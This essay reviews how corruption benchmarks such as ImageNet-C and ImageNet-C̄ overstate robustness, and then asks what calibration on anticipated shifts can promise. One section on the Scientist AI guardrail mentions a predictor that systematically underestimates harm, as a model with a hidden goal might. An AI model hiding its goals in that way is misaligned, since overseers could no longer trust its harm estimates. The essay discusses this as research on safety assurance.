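Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the size of the square and the strength of the noise by testing on Gaussian noise. Among the versions that reached a minimum accuracy on clean test pictures, they picked the one that lost the least accuracy under Gaussian noise. They argued that this kept the selection from overfitting to the benchmark, and that robustness to Gaussian noise correlates with a better mCE. The argument is weak because the benchmark's 15 corruptions include Gaussian noise and two similar kinds of noise.

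They did check whether the gains came only from noise, by recomputing the score without the three noise corruptions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average error relative to standard training fell to 0.872 over all 12 corruptions, but only to 0.969 over the nine that weren't noise. Summed over the corruptions, the total reduction is 12 × 0.128 = 1.54, and the nine contribute 9 × 0.031 = 0.28 of it, so the three noise corruptions account for about 82% of the gain.

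Patch Gaussian did better on other versions of the test. On the released ImageNet-C files, where JPEG compression alters the corruptions, noise accounts for under half of ResNet-50's gain. For the larger ResNet-200, on the uncompressed version, it accounts for about two thirds. Patch Gaussian clearly helps with corruptions other than noise, but how much it helps depends heavily on the network and the files.

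Removing the corruptions labelled "noise" still leaves some that resemble noise. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian also has a low MSD to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random. Its MMD was low for the noise corruptions and high for every other kind, so its typical output resembles noise, not just an occasional sample. They therefore expected it to do poorly on dissimilar corruptions.

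An earlier paper, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, reports that training with Gaussian noise improves robustness to corruptions that mostly affect fine detail but reduces it for corruptions that mostly affect broad, smooth variation. It suggests using a more diverse set of augmentations to address this.

### Building ImageNet-C̄

If similarity explains much of the improvement on ImageNet-C, the improvement should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ to test this prediction:

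1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour changes and effects that hide part of the picture. They made each in ten strengths and kept the pictures recognisable to people.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten of the corruptions at five strengths. They accepted a candidate only if a network with default augmentation had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
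3. For every corruption in a candidate set, they found the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and averaged these distances over the set. Since they were now comparing corruptions with one another, they used the MMD.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to this distance on average, and kept the top ten.

The limit on difficulty matters because stronger distortions tend to lie farther away. Without it, the procedure would have picked the harshest corruptions, and every method would have scored worse. Mintun and colleagues also fixed the procedure before looking at the results for any special augmentation, so they were not choosing corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

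The ten that remained include checkerboard patterns, concentric waves, sparkles, several smooth or grainy noise textures, and the distortion of a picture seen through rippling water. The same procedure gave a partly different set of ten for CIFAR-10.

### How much of each gain survives

The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 networks. The gains are percentage-point reductions in error compared with default augmentation, and the last column is the gain on the new set divided by the gain on the old one.

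| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C̄ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
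| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Stylized-ImageNet gives training pictures the textures of other images, and ANT adds noise that a second network was trained to make harmful. DeepAugment distorts pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights. For ANT and the two DeepAugment rows, Mintun and colleagues used published networks with somewhat different training settings, so those gains are less exact.

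AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, with errors of 49.2% and 49.3%, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer AugMix. But on the new corruptions, AugMix keeps 5.3 points of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps only 1.1. The order is the same on CIFAR-10, though the losses are smaller. AugMix keeps 11.1 points of a 15.9-point gain, and Patch Gaussian keeps 3.3 of 10.0.

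Errors would also rise if one set were harder than the other in general. This is unlikely because the default network's error is almost the same on both sets, but Mintun and colleagues matched the sets using a network trained the same way. They therefore tested five other networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation.

| Network | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
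| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Noisy Student | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4% | 41.6% |

Three of the five do better on the new set, one is nearly unchanged and one is about a point worse, whereas all seven augmentation methods in the previous table do worse. This contrast is good evidence that the losses are related to the augmentations.

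The control doesn't establish that similarity is the only cause, because the five networks differ from ResNet-50 in design as well as in training. Researchers may also have tried several versions of an augmentation and published the one with the best benchmark score. Some of the gain would then disappear on any new set, similar or not. That would also be benchmark leakage, but through the choice of model rather than the training pictures.

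### The limits of the new test

Among the broader methods, AutoAugment, AugMix and both versions of DeepAugment keep between 55% and 65% of their gains on the new corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix still lowers the error by 9.4 points on them, more than AugMix alone did on the original corruptions. Mintun and colleagues take this as a reason for optimism about robustness to unknown corruptions. Stylized-ImageNet is also a broad method and doesn't obviously resemble any test corruption, but it keeps only a third of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with disturbances of fine detail, which are less common in the new set.

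An average improvement over ten corruptions can also come largely from one of them. AugMix cut the error on "blue sample noise" from 68.6% to 43.2%, which accounts for 2.5 points of its 5.3-point average improvement. For Patch Gaussian, the same corruption accounts for about 0.8 of 1.1 points.

Blue sample noise probably shouldn't have been in the set. Mintun and colleagues concede that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that its large distance may be an error of their measure, perhaps because it scatters dark pixels while impulse noise scatters bright ones. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, the default error would be 57.4%, compared with 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AutoAugment's gain would almost disappear, and AugMix would keep about a third of its original gain.

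The checkerboard may have a similar problem. AutoAugment did best on it, and Mintun and colleagues point out that AutoAugment's geometric operations leave empty areas in a picture, similar to the squares the checkerboard covers. An augmentation can therefore overlap with the new set even though that set is far from ImageNet-C.

Without those two corruptions, the inflation looks worse than in the table. But dropping them after seeing the results could bias the comparison, and eight corruptions is a very small sample. It is reasonable to conclude that a substantial part of the benchmark gains comes from similarity to the benchmark, though nobody can say precisely how much. Mintun and colleagues say that single benchmarks and aggregate scores are probably not enough to evaluate robustness.

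### Similarity as coverage

People can agree that training on similar pictures lowers the error and still disagree about whether this is a fault. Networks do generalise within a class of similar transformations. For example, training on overlaid shifts helps with motion blur, even though the two are different operations. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many dissimilar augmentations lowers accuracy much less than adding a few similar ones raises it. Designers could therefore combine many operations to prepare networks for many kinds of corruption, including some the designers hadn't thought of.

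*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) uses three wide families of random transformations, which filter a picture, bend it smoothly or remap its colours. It then mixes the results much as AugMix does. The paper reports that the mixtures often look like test corruptions. For example, mixed spatial distortions resemble zoom blur, and mixed colour changes resemble noise.

Modas and colleagues measured how closely augmented pictures resemble corrupted ones. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, made 100 augmented versions of each, and found the version nearest to each of the picture's 75 corrupted copies, using a different feature network from Mintun and colleagues. The average distance from a corrupted copy, in thousandths, was 25.4 to the clean picture, 17.5 to the nearest AugMix version and 7.7 to the nearest PRIME version. On ImageNet-C, PRIME's accuracy was 55.0% and AugMix's was 48.3%.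 Modas and colleagues say that the greater similarity may explain PRIME's better results, which agrees with Mintun and colleagues' main finding.

The PRIME paper doesn't treat the similarity between its augmentations and the benchmark's corruptions as a flaw. It argues that augmentation should cover as much as possible of the space of distortions, and that being near the benchmark's corruptions is a sign of good coverage. PRIME also leaves out additive noise because most corruption benchmarks disallow it in training. Even so, in a test on 100 ImageNet classes, the colour transformations alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%, while accuracy on the weather corruptions stayed about the same (54.8% and 54.4%). PRIME therefore follows the rule against training with noise, but its colour mixtures provide much of the benefit that training with noise would have given.

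A method can be close to ImageNet-C because it is close to almost every plausible corruption, or because its designers adjusted it with ImageNet-C in mind. Either way, it would have a small distance to the benchmark and a good score. Only a method of the first kind should keep its gain on corruptions from outside the benchmark.

This also explains how researchers can disagree about whether a method overlaps with the test. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, describes the augmentations of AugMix and DeepAugment as "disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions". The lists of operations are disjoint, but the resulting pictures may still be similar, and in Mintun and colleagues' experiments the similarity of the pictures predicted the error.

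*The Many Faces of Robustness* also defends the benchmark with experiments on naturally blurred photographs, which suggest that improvements on ImageNet-C track improvements on real corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared accuracy on artificial corruptions with accuracy on ACDC, a set of pictures with real corruptions, and found correlations of about 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the measure. If the corruptions in a benchmark are the ones that occur in real photographs, it is sensible to train on similar pictures. The score then overstates robustness to corruptions in general, but not necessarily to those particular ones. Mintun and colleagues propose that gains will carry over to real corruptions that resemble the artificial ones, but probably not to others.

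### Later use of ImageNet-C̄

Other researchers have mostly adopted ImageNet-C̄ as an addition to ImageNet-C. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) call it complementary because the original corruptions don't fully cover real-world variation. They also tested widely used networks on both sets and on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for the distance and shape of objects in the scene. Siedel and colleagues also report results on both the original corruptions and those introduced in ImageNet-C̄.

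*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, a 2024 paper that also uses the set, describes its corruptions as "perceptually dissimilar but conceptually similar" to the originals. This fairly summarizes the set's limits. Like ImageNet-C, it consists of artificially altered versions of the same ImageNet photographs, so it contains no new objects, places or cameras.

ImageNet-C̄ may also become less independent as people design new augmentations. Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, not from future augmentations. *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024), for example, tests an augmentation based on the regular waves of Fourier analysis on ImageNet-C̄, among other sets. Two of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C̄, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, are also regular wave patterns. A good result on those two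 could have the same explanation as Patch Gaussian's good results on noise. Avoiding this would require measuring the distance between each new augmentation and the test corruptions, or building a new set of corruptions.

### Correlated corruptions within ImageNet-C

In a benchmark with 15 corruptions, several may test nearly the same ability. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far training on one corruption protects a network against another. They call two corruptions overlapping when robustness to one is correlated with robustness to the other. They compare corruptions within a test, whereas Mintun and colleagues compare training with the test.

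Laugros and colleagues begin with a robustness score R, a network's accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. For two corruptions c₁ and c₂, they train one network with c₁, an identical one with c₂ and a standard one with neither. The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\},$$

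where m₁ and m₂ are the networks trained with c₁ and c₂, and std is the standard one. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested corruption itself. Suppose training on blur raises the blur score from 0.5 to 0.9, and training on noise raises it to 0.6. The first fraction is then 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If training on blur gives half the benefit of noise training when the test is noise, the second is 0.5, and the overlapping score is 0.375. A score of 1 means that the two corruptions are interchangeable for this purpose, and 0 means that training on one doesn't help with the other.

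Laugros and colleagues computed this score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes, and got very similar results with two different network designs. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture, overlapped considerably. An augmentation that helps with one of them will therefore tend to help with several others, and the average will partly count the same improvement several times.

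They then divided the benchmark into the eight corruptions that overlap most with the rest (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. They tested published networks on both groups and on two new corruptions with an overlapping score of zero with every corruption in ImageNet-C. "Border" covers the edges of a picture with a single shade, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

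| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Every method improved more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. ANT improved by 21 points on the first group and by 5 on the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich justified inferring general robustness from ImageNet-C results by the number and diversity of its corruptions. This result weakens that justification, because the 15 corruptions provide fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence.

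On border and obstruction, three of the four methods were worse than standard training. The fourth, AugMix, was slightly better on border and no different on obstruction. DeepAugment had the best results in both benchmark groups but the worst on both new corruptions. Two corruptions are too few to show that robustness to ImageNet-C generally reduces robustness elsewhere, but they show that it can fail to help with something as ordinary as an object in front of the lens.

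Obstruction is almost the same operation as Cutout, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix because they judged that it overlapped with ImageNet-C. Laugros and colleagues found no overlap between obstruction and any of its 15 corruptions. Judging similarity by eye can therefore exclude an augmentation that gives little advantage on the test, and can also allow one that gives a large advantage.

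## The case that readiness for expected shifts gives no assurance about unexpected ones

Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ from effects that people had already thought of. Every robustness test has this limit, because researchers can keep a shift out of training but can't test one that nobody has thought of.

People who take the third view can accept much of the other two. They can agree that designers may legitimately use what they know about stain colour in tissue slides, and that an honest test would show a real gain at new hospitals. They object to treating good results on the shifts designers expected as grounds for confidence about shifts they didn't expect. If a laboratory starts preserving tissue with a new chemical that changes the shape of the cells, the stain augmentation gives no reason to think the model will remain accurate.

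This step matters most for safety. The self-driving car in Guo and colleagues' example can fall back on its other sensors in time only if its network's confidence drops when its accuracy does, so the car most needs reliable confidence in conditions nobody prepared for.

### The missing premise

An argument from robustness results to safety runs roughly as follows:

1. Under the shifts that the designers anticipated, the model's confidence agrees with its accuracy.
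2. In use, the model will also meet shifts that nobody anticipated.
3. *Linking assumption, usually missing:* if confidence agrees with accuracy under the anticipated shifts, it will also agree under the unanticipated ones.
4. Therefore, the model's confidence will agree with its accuracy throughout its use.

Tests can support the first premise, and experience supports the second. The conclusion also needs the linking assumption, which tests on anticipated shifts alone can't establish. Hendrycks and Dietterich relied on a similar assumption about accuracy. Two short derivations show how much the conclusion depends on the version of the assumption that concerns confidence.

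### Two worlds that agree on every test

Suppose a model judges from photographs whether a fruit is ripe. Its designers trained and tested it only on photographs taken in daylight, where orange fruit is ripe and green fruit is not. A shop then installs an unusual lamp, and the model receives pictures of fruit that looks orange.

Now imagine two worlds that are the same in every tested condition. In world R, the lamp leaves colours alone, and all the orange-looking fruit is ripe. In world U, the lamp makes green fruit look orange, and all of it is unripe. The training data and test results are the same in both worlds, so the designers would build the same model. The new pictures are also the same, so the model would give the same answer. If p is the probability it assigns to "ripe", its distance from the truth is

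$$\text{gap}_R = 1 - p, \qquad \text{gap}_U = p, \qquad \max(1-p,\ p) \ge 0.5.$$

The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. A model that assigns "ripe" a probability of 90% is off by 0.1 in world R and by 0.9 in world U. Choosing p = 0.5 minimizes the larger gap, but the model is then off by 0.5 in both worlds. More daylight pictures would not help, because the two worlds are identical on all of them.

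A model can avoid this result by tossing a coin to pick "ripe" or "unripe" and reporting 50% confidence. It will be right about half the time in either world, so its confidence will match its accuracy. The answer contains no information about the fruit, but it could still be useful for safety, because a shopkeeper who sees 50% confidence knows to check.

To lower its confidence only under the lamp, however, the model would have to detect that something had changed. That may be possible if the lamp gives the whole picture a strange tint. If the pictures look just like daylight pictures, the model can't lower its confidence under the lamp without also lowering it in daylight.

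### A small average gap can hide a large one

People might hope to settle for good calibration on average, since unanticipated shifts are presumably rare. Let ε be the share of use that is unanticipated, g the gap between confidence and accuracy in the rest, and u the gap within the unanticipated share. The overall gap G then satisfies

$$G \le (1-\varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,u, \qquad u \le 1.$$

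If 5% of use is unanticipated and the gap on anticipated use is 0.02, the overall gap can reach 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, all at 100% confidence. It gets 9,310 of the 9,500 anticipated cases right (98%) and all 500 unanticipated cases wrong. Its overall accuracy is 93.1%, which is 0.069 below its confidence.

An overall gap of 0.069 may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs. In all 500 unanticipated cases, though, the model gave a wrong answer with full confidence. For those cases, where someone may most need a warning, the calculation guarantees only that the gap is at most 1.

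The overall gap between confidence and accuracy can even be zero. Suppose a model makes every prediction with 90% confidence. It is right 92% of the time in anticipated conditions, which make up 95% of its use, and 52% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 90%, because slight underconfidence in the anticipated conditions offsets overconfidence of 38 percentage points in the others.

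The mixture calculation does offer some assurance, because if ε is small, we can bound the average damage without knowing how the model behaves in unanticipated conditions. But this requires evidence about how often those conditions occur, and the average is a poor guide if errors in them do far more harm than ordinary errors.

### Safety arguments that rely on predicted probabilities

*Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that many proposals for safer AI rely on calibrated probabilities instead of goal-directed action. One prominent example is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents. A Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, rather than plan and act to achieve goals.

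One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the guardrail would block the action if the risk exceeded what people would accept. To avoid overconfidence, Bengio and colleagues propose training the system to estimate how reliable its own outputs are. They also say that its training has a single best solution, which the system should approach more closely with more computing power. People would most need the harm estimates for actions without close precedents, where test results give the least support for them.

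A 2026 follow-up from the nonprofit LawZero states more exactly what this solution is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start from a prior P₀, which gives every possible account of the world a probability before any data comes in. Updating it on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

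The core of the system, the Predictor, learns to approximate Pₙ. It would be honest in the sense that its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects of giving those answers.

An honest answer can still be wrong because, as Bengio and colleagues say in the 2026 paper, Pₙ may be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They promise safety relative to Pₙ, not to the true state of the world, and they leave open whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards. The promise also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data.

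Their main theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm across many questions, as a system with a hidden goal might. But they still use Pₙ to define which Predictors are dangerous, so if Pₙ wrongly treats a new kind of action as harmless, a Predictor that agrees with it can count as safe.

Bengio and colleagues write that this turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into an optimisation problem, because more computing power brings the Predictor closer to Pₙ. But the original problem remains, because Pₙ may be wrong about conditions that the data didn't cover, and more computing power can't settle whether it is.

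The published summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes a bolder claim: "When such a system expresses high confidence, we can trust it." It adds that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In the fruit example, however, an honest system could report 90% confidence that each fruit was ripe and be wrong every time. The formal argument supports trusting the system not to deceive anyone, but it supports trusting the system's answer only where Pₙ is reliable.

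Another possible source of assurance is consistency. A Scientist AI can answer a question X directly or by averaging over possible explanations z, and its training penalises inconsistencies. As *Latent Coherence* explains, the two routes agree when the probabilities satisfy

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

For example, suppose a system gives a 30% probability of ice on a road, a 50% chance of skidding on ice and a 10% chance of skidding without it. It should then give an overall chance of skidding of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. Engineers can check this without knowing whether any car skidded, even in a new condition. A mismatch proves at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but a match doesn't show they are right, because cars might skid on this kind of ice 90% of the time.

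*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) focuses more on who has to provide the evidence. It argues that, above some thresholds of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. A system in use will meet conditions its developers didn't anticipate, so good results on anticipated shifts could meet this standard only alongside evidence for an assumption linking them to performance on unanticipated ones. Developers who couldn't tell world R from world U would not be entitled to assume that they were in the convenient one.

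### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Vehicle engineers face the same problem, and their safety standards treat unknown conditions separately. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. A car's camera system can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies, and defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from the hazardous behaviour they cause.

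ISO's list of causes includes a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions. ISO says such causes are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. As Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains, a scenario is either safe or unsafe, and either known or unknown. For an automated car, the four areas might contain cases like these:

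| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry, empty road at noon | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | A new paint colour on other cars that makes no difference | A lorry carrying traffic lights, which the car mistakes for signals |

ISO's 2021 draft of the standard calls known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown ones Area 3. Engineers evaluate the two separately. For known scenarios, they check the car's sensing, planning and physical controls, then the whole system, and evaluate the remaining risk. They can't write a test for a scenario they don't know about, but long test drives may reveal one. According to Ansys, turning unknown hazards into known ones is a priority.

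Unknown hazards will remain when the car goes on sale, so ISO also asks for an evaluation of the risk they pose. The 2022 edition adds a clause on the period after customers start using the function, and ISO gives monitoring incidents on the road as an example of a measure for this period.

ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the safety argument for driver assistance and automated driving, in which engineers show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe. This resembles the mixture calculation, in which a small ε limits the average damage. The car's network doesn't need reliable confidence in unknown scenarios as long as they are rare enough.

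This argument has its own linking assumption, that how often unknown hazards appear during testing is a good guide to how often they will appear later. Suppose test cars complete 3,000 trips without meeting a new hazard. If the trips are independent and representative of later use, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 trips will involve one. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a country with different road signs and weather, the test trips are no longer representative.

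### Why shifts are not arbitrary

The two-worlds argument may seem to prove too much, since nothing in it is specific to machine learning. The evidence for any scientific law is also compatible with a world in which the law fails tomorrow, which philosophers call the problem of induction. If that possibility removed all assurance, nobody could rely on a bridge on a day slightly colder than any it had withstood. Tests of anticipated shifts would also give no assurance, because tomorrow's fog might differ from the fog in the test.

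Real shifts also have causes, and different shifts can share them. Smoke scatters light in some of the same ways as fog, and a new camera works by the same optics as an old one. An engineer who knows this can rule out many logically possible shifts. On ImageNet-C̄, several broad augmentations kept more than half of their gains on corruptions chosen for being dissimilar, which suggests that success on one shift is sometimes informative about another.

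But Laugros and colleagues found limits to this regularity in their border and obstruction tests. Designers therefore can't work out which gains will carry over just from the fact that shifts have causes.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that readiness for expected shifts is never evidence about other shifts, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that readiness gives no assurance by itself. Applying test results to later cases of a tested shift assumes that those cases come from the same population as the tested ones, and researchers can check this by collecting a new sample. They can't collect a sample of a shift that nobody has identified, so support for applying the results there has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of optics.

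### A prior over possible worlds

A Bayesian gives each possible world a prior probability and updates it on the data D. For the fruit example, the rule is

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(U \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid U)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(U)}.$$

The daylight pictures are equally likely in both worlds, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the data leave the odds unchanged. If these are the only two worlds and R has prior probability w, the Bayesian's probability of "ripe" under the lamp is also w.

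This probability can still be useful. If R is the real world with probability w, the expected gap is w(1 − w) + (1 − w)w = 2w(1 − w), or about 0.02 for w = 0.99. A Bayesian with accurate priors for many unrelated new conditions will usually do well. But if the real world is U, the gap under this lamp is 0.99. If many of the priors rest on the same mistaken assumption, the Bayesian will be wrong about many conditions at once.

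The assurance therefore depends on where the prior comes from. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest one that favours causal models with short descriptions. A rule that orange fruit is ripe is shorter than the same rule with an exception for certain lamps. Preferring the shorter rule is often sensible, but some lamps do distort colours. A system trained on data about the world in general, instead of on one task, could do better because measurements of the lamp's light would count as evidence for R or U even without labelled pictures of fruit.

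Bengio and colleagues also state other assumptions that affect what their argument can promise in a new condition.

| Assumption | What it means | What it leaves open in a new condition |
|---|---|---|
| A correct model is available | At least one of the causal models considered describes the world correctly | Whether that model has enough weight after the available data |
| The data are informative | As the dataset grows without limit, it reveals everything about the causal model that observable facts could reveal | Whether today's dataset reveals enough |
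| Mechanisms are shared | Every future event follows a causal mechanism that also governed some past event | Whether past data showed what that mechanism does in this condition |
| The Predictor converges in use | With more training, it comes close to Pₙ on all but a vanishing share of the questions it receives | How wrong it is on the rest, and whether Pₙ is right |
| The guardrail is adequate | According to Pₙ, the guarded system adds no more than an accepted amount of risk | Whether Pₙ estimates the risk correctly |

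The assumption of shared mechanisms comes closest to supplying the missing link between past and future. Bengio and colleagues describe it as the idea that causal laws don't change over time. It rules out a world where the laws of optics change tomorrow, so it answers the most extreme version of the problem of induction. But it doesn't rule out world U, because the same optics governs the lamp in both worlds and the daylight pictures don't show what happens under that lamp.

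The convergence assumption gives the same kind of assurance as the mixture calculation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. They expect training to make such questions rarer, but that doesn't limit how wrong the Predictor can be on the ones that remain.

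A guardrail has an advantage here because it can work without determining which possible world is real. The 2026 paper's guardrail withholds a proposed output if it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(P/(1 − P)), by at least a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the probability of harm without the output is 0.1%. Suppose also that the output changes nothing in one possible world and makes harm certain in another.

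If Pₙ gives the harmful world a probability of 1%, the predicted risk rises to about 1.1%. The log-odds rise by about 2.4, so the guardrail withholds the output even though it is very probably harmless under Pₙ. If Pₙ gives the harmful world a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.01 and the guardrail lets the output through. For safety, the prior therefore has to give harmful possibilities enough probability, which is easier than describing the world accurately. But with a very cautious prior, the guardrail will also block many harmless outputs in unfamiliar conditions.

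Withholding the output must also be safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding it is the conservative choice and say that settings where doing so carries its own risk need a separate analysis. A medical system can often leave the decision to a doctor, but an automated car that runs into thick smoke on a motorway has to do something, and both braking and driving on could cause a crash.

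## Which knowledge may be used before the test

Engineers who expect thick smoke on motorways can train a car's network on pictures of smoke, and few people would object. Researchers who expect fog in ImageNet-C and train on pictures of fog are also preparing for a shift they know about, but they break the benchmark's rule. The views first differ here, with people who want expected shifts built in thinking of the engineers and people who worry about overlap thinking of the researchers.

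*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes the two situations. It studies domain generalisation, where a model learns from several domains and is tested on one it has never seen. One of its seven datasets, Rotated MNIST, consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with each angle as a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it "off-limits" to augment these digits with rotations. The dataset's makers created the domains by rotating digits, so anyone who reads the description knows exactly what will change. When domains arise naturally, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it sensible to use prior knowledge. Whether rotation is a fair augmentation therefore depends on how the model's designers know that the test images will be rotated.

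Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also object to image leakage between training and test domains. The usual version of Rotated MNIST builds every domain from the same 1,000 digits, so a network tested on a digit at 75 degrees has already trained on that digit at other angles. They give each domain its own digits instead.

### Four questions to ask of a robustness result

The following questions combine points that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Mintun and colleagues, and others make separately.

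1. Did the designers' knowledge come from the place where people will use the model, or from the benchmark?
2. Would they have built the same method if the benchmark had contained different shifts?
3. Did anyone use the test shifts to choose between versions of the model?
4. Is the claim about a list of named shifts, or about shifts that nobody has foreseen?

A method can be based on legitimate knowledge of where it will be used and still have a setting that was improperly tuned on the test. For example, an engineer might learn about staining from pathologists, then adjust the strength of the stain augmentation until accuracy peaks on slides from the test hospital.

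Nobody can rerun history with a different benchmark, so question 2 can only be answered with indirect evidence. That evidence is stronger if the designers published the method before the benchmark existed, or gave a reason for it unrelated to the benchmark. For example, AutoAugment's search aimed at accuracy on clean pictures, so it would presumably have produced the same result whatever ImageNet-C contained. That result still includes contrast changes, which are also in ImageNet-C, so a method can overlap with a benchmark even if the benchmark didn't influence its design.

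Dependence on the benchmark can also lower a score. Hendrycks and colleagues left noise and blur out of AugMix because ImageNet-C contains them. If the benchmark had contained rotations instead, they would presumably have left out rotations and been free to keep noise. A company that expects grainy pictures would do better to include noise.

How much it matters that a team used knowledge of the test beforehand depends on what the team claims. A team that trains on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions can say that its model handles those 15 without misleading anyone, but the same score is misleading as evidence of robustness in general.

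Two projects from 2025 are harder to judge than the older cases. *BIRD* (Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2025) trains one network on corrupted pictures and uses it to make a second network robust. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepBench, which picks test corruptions to suit a description of where the model will be used. The table applies the questions to these two and five simpler cases.

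| Case | Source of the knowledge | Same method with another benchmark? | Test shifts used in selection? | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying stain colour for a new hospital | Place of use | Yes | Not if designers tune on other hospitals' slides | Hospitals that differ in staining |
| AugMix with its exclusions | General image operations, minus those in the benchmark | No, the exclusions would differ | The exclusions don't settle this | Corruptions outside its list of operations, with smaller gains on dissimilar ones |
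| Patch Gaussian tested on noise | Two earlier augmentations | The idea yes, the settings perhaps not | Yes, Gaussian noise | Noise and corruptions that resemble it |
| Tuning settings on the test corruptions | Benchmark | No | Yes | The listed corruptions |
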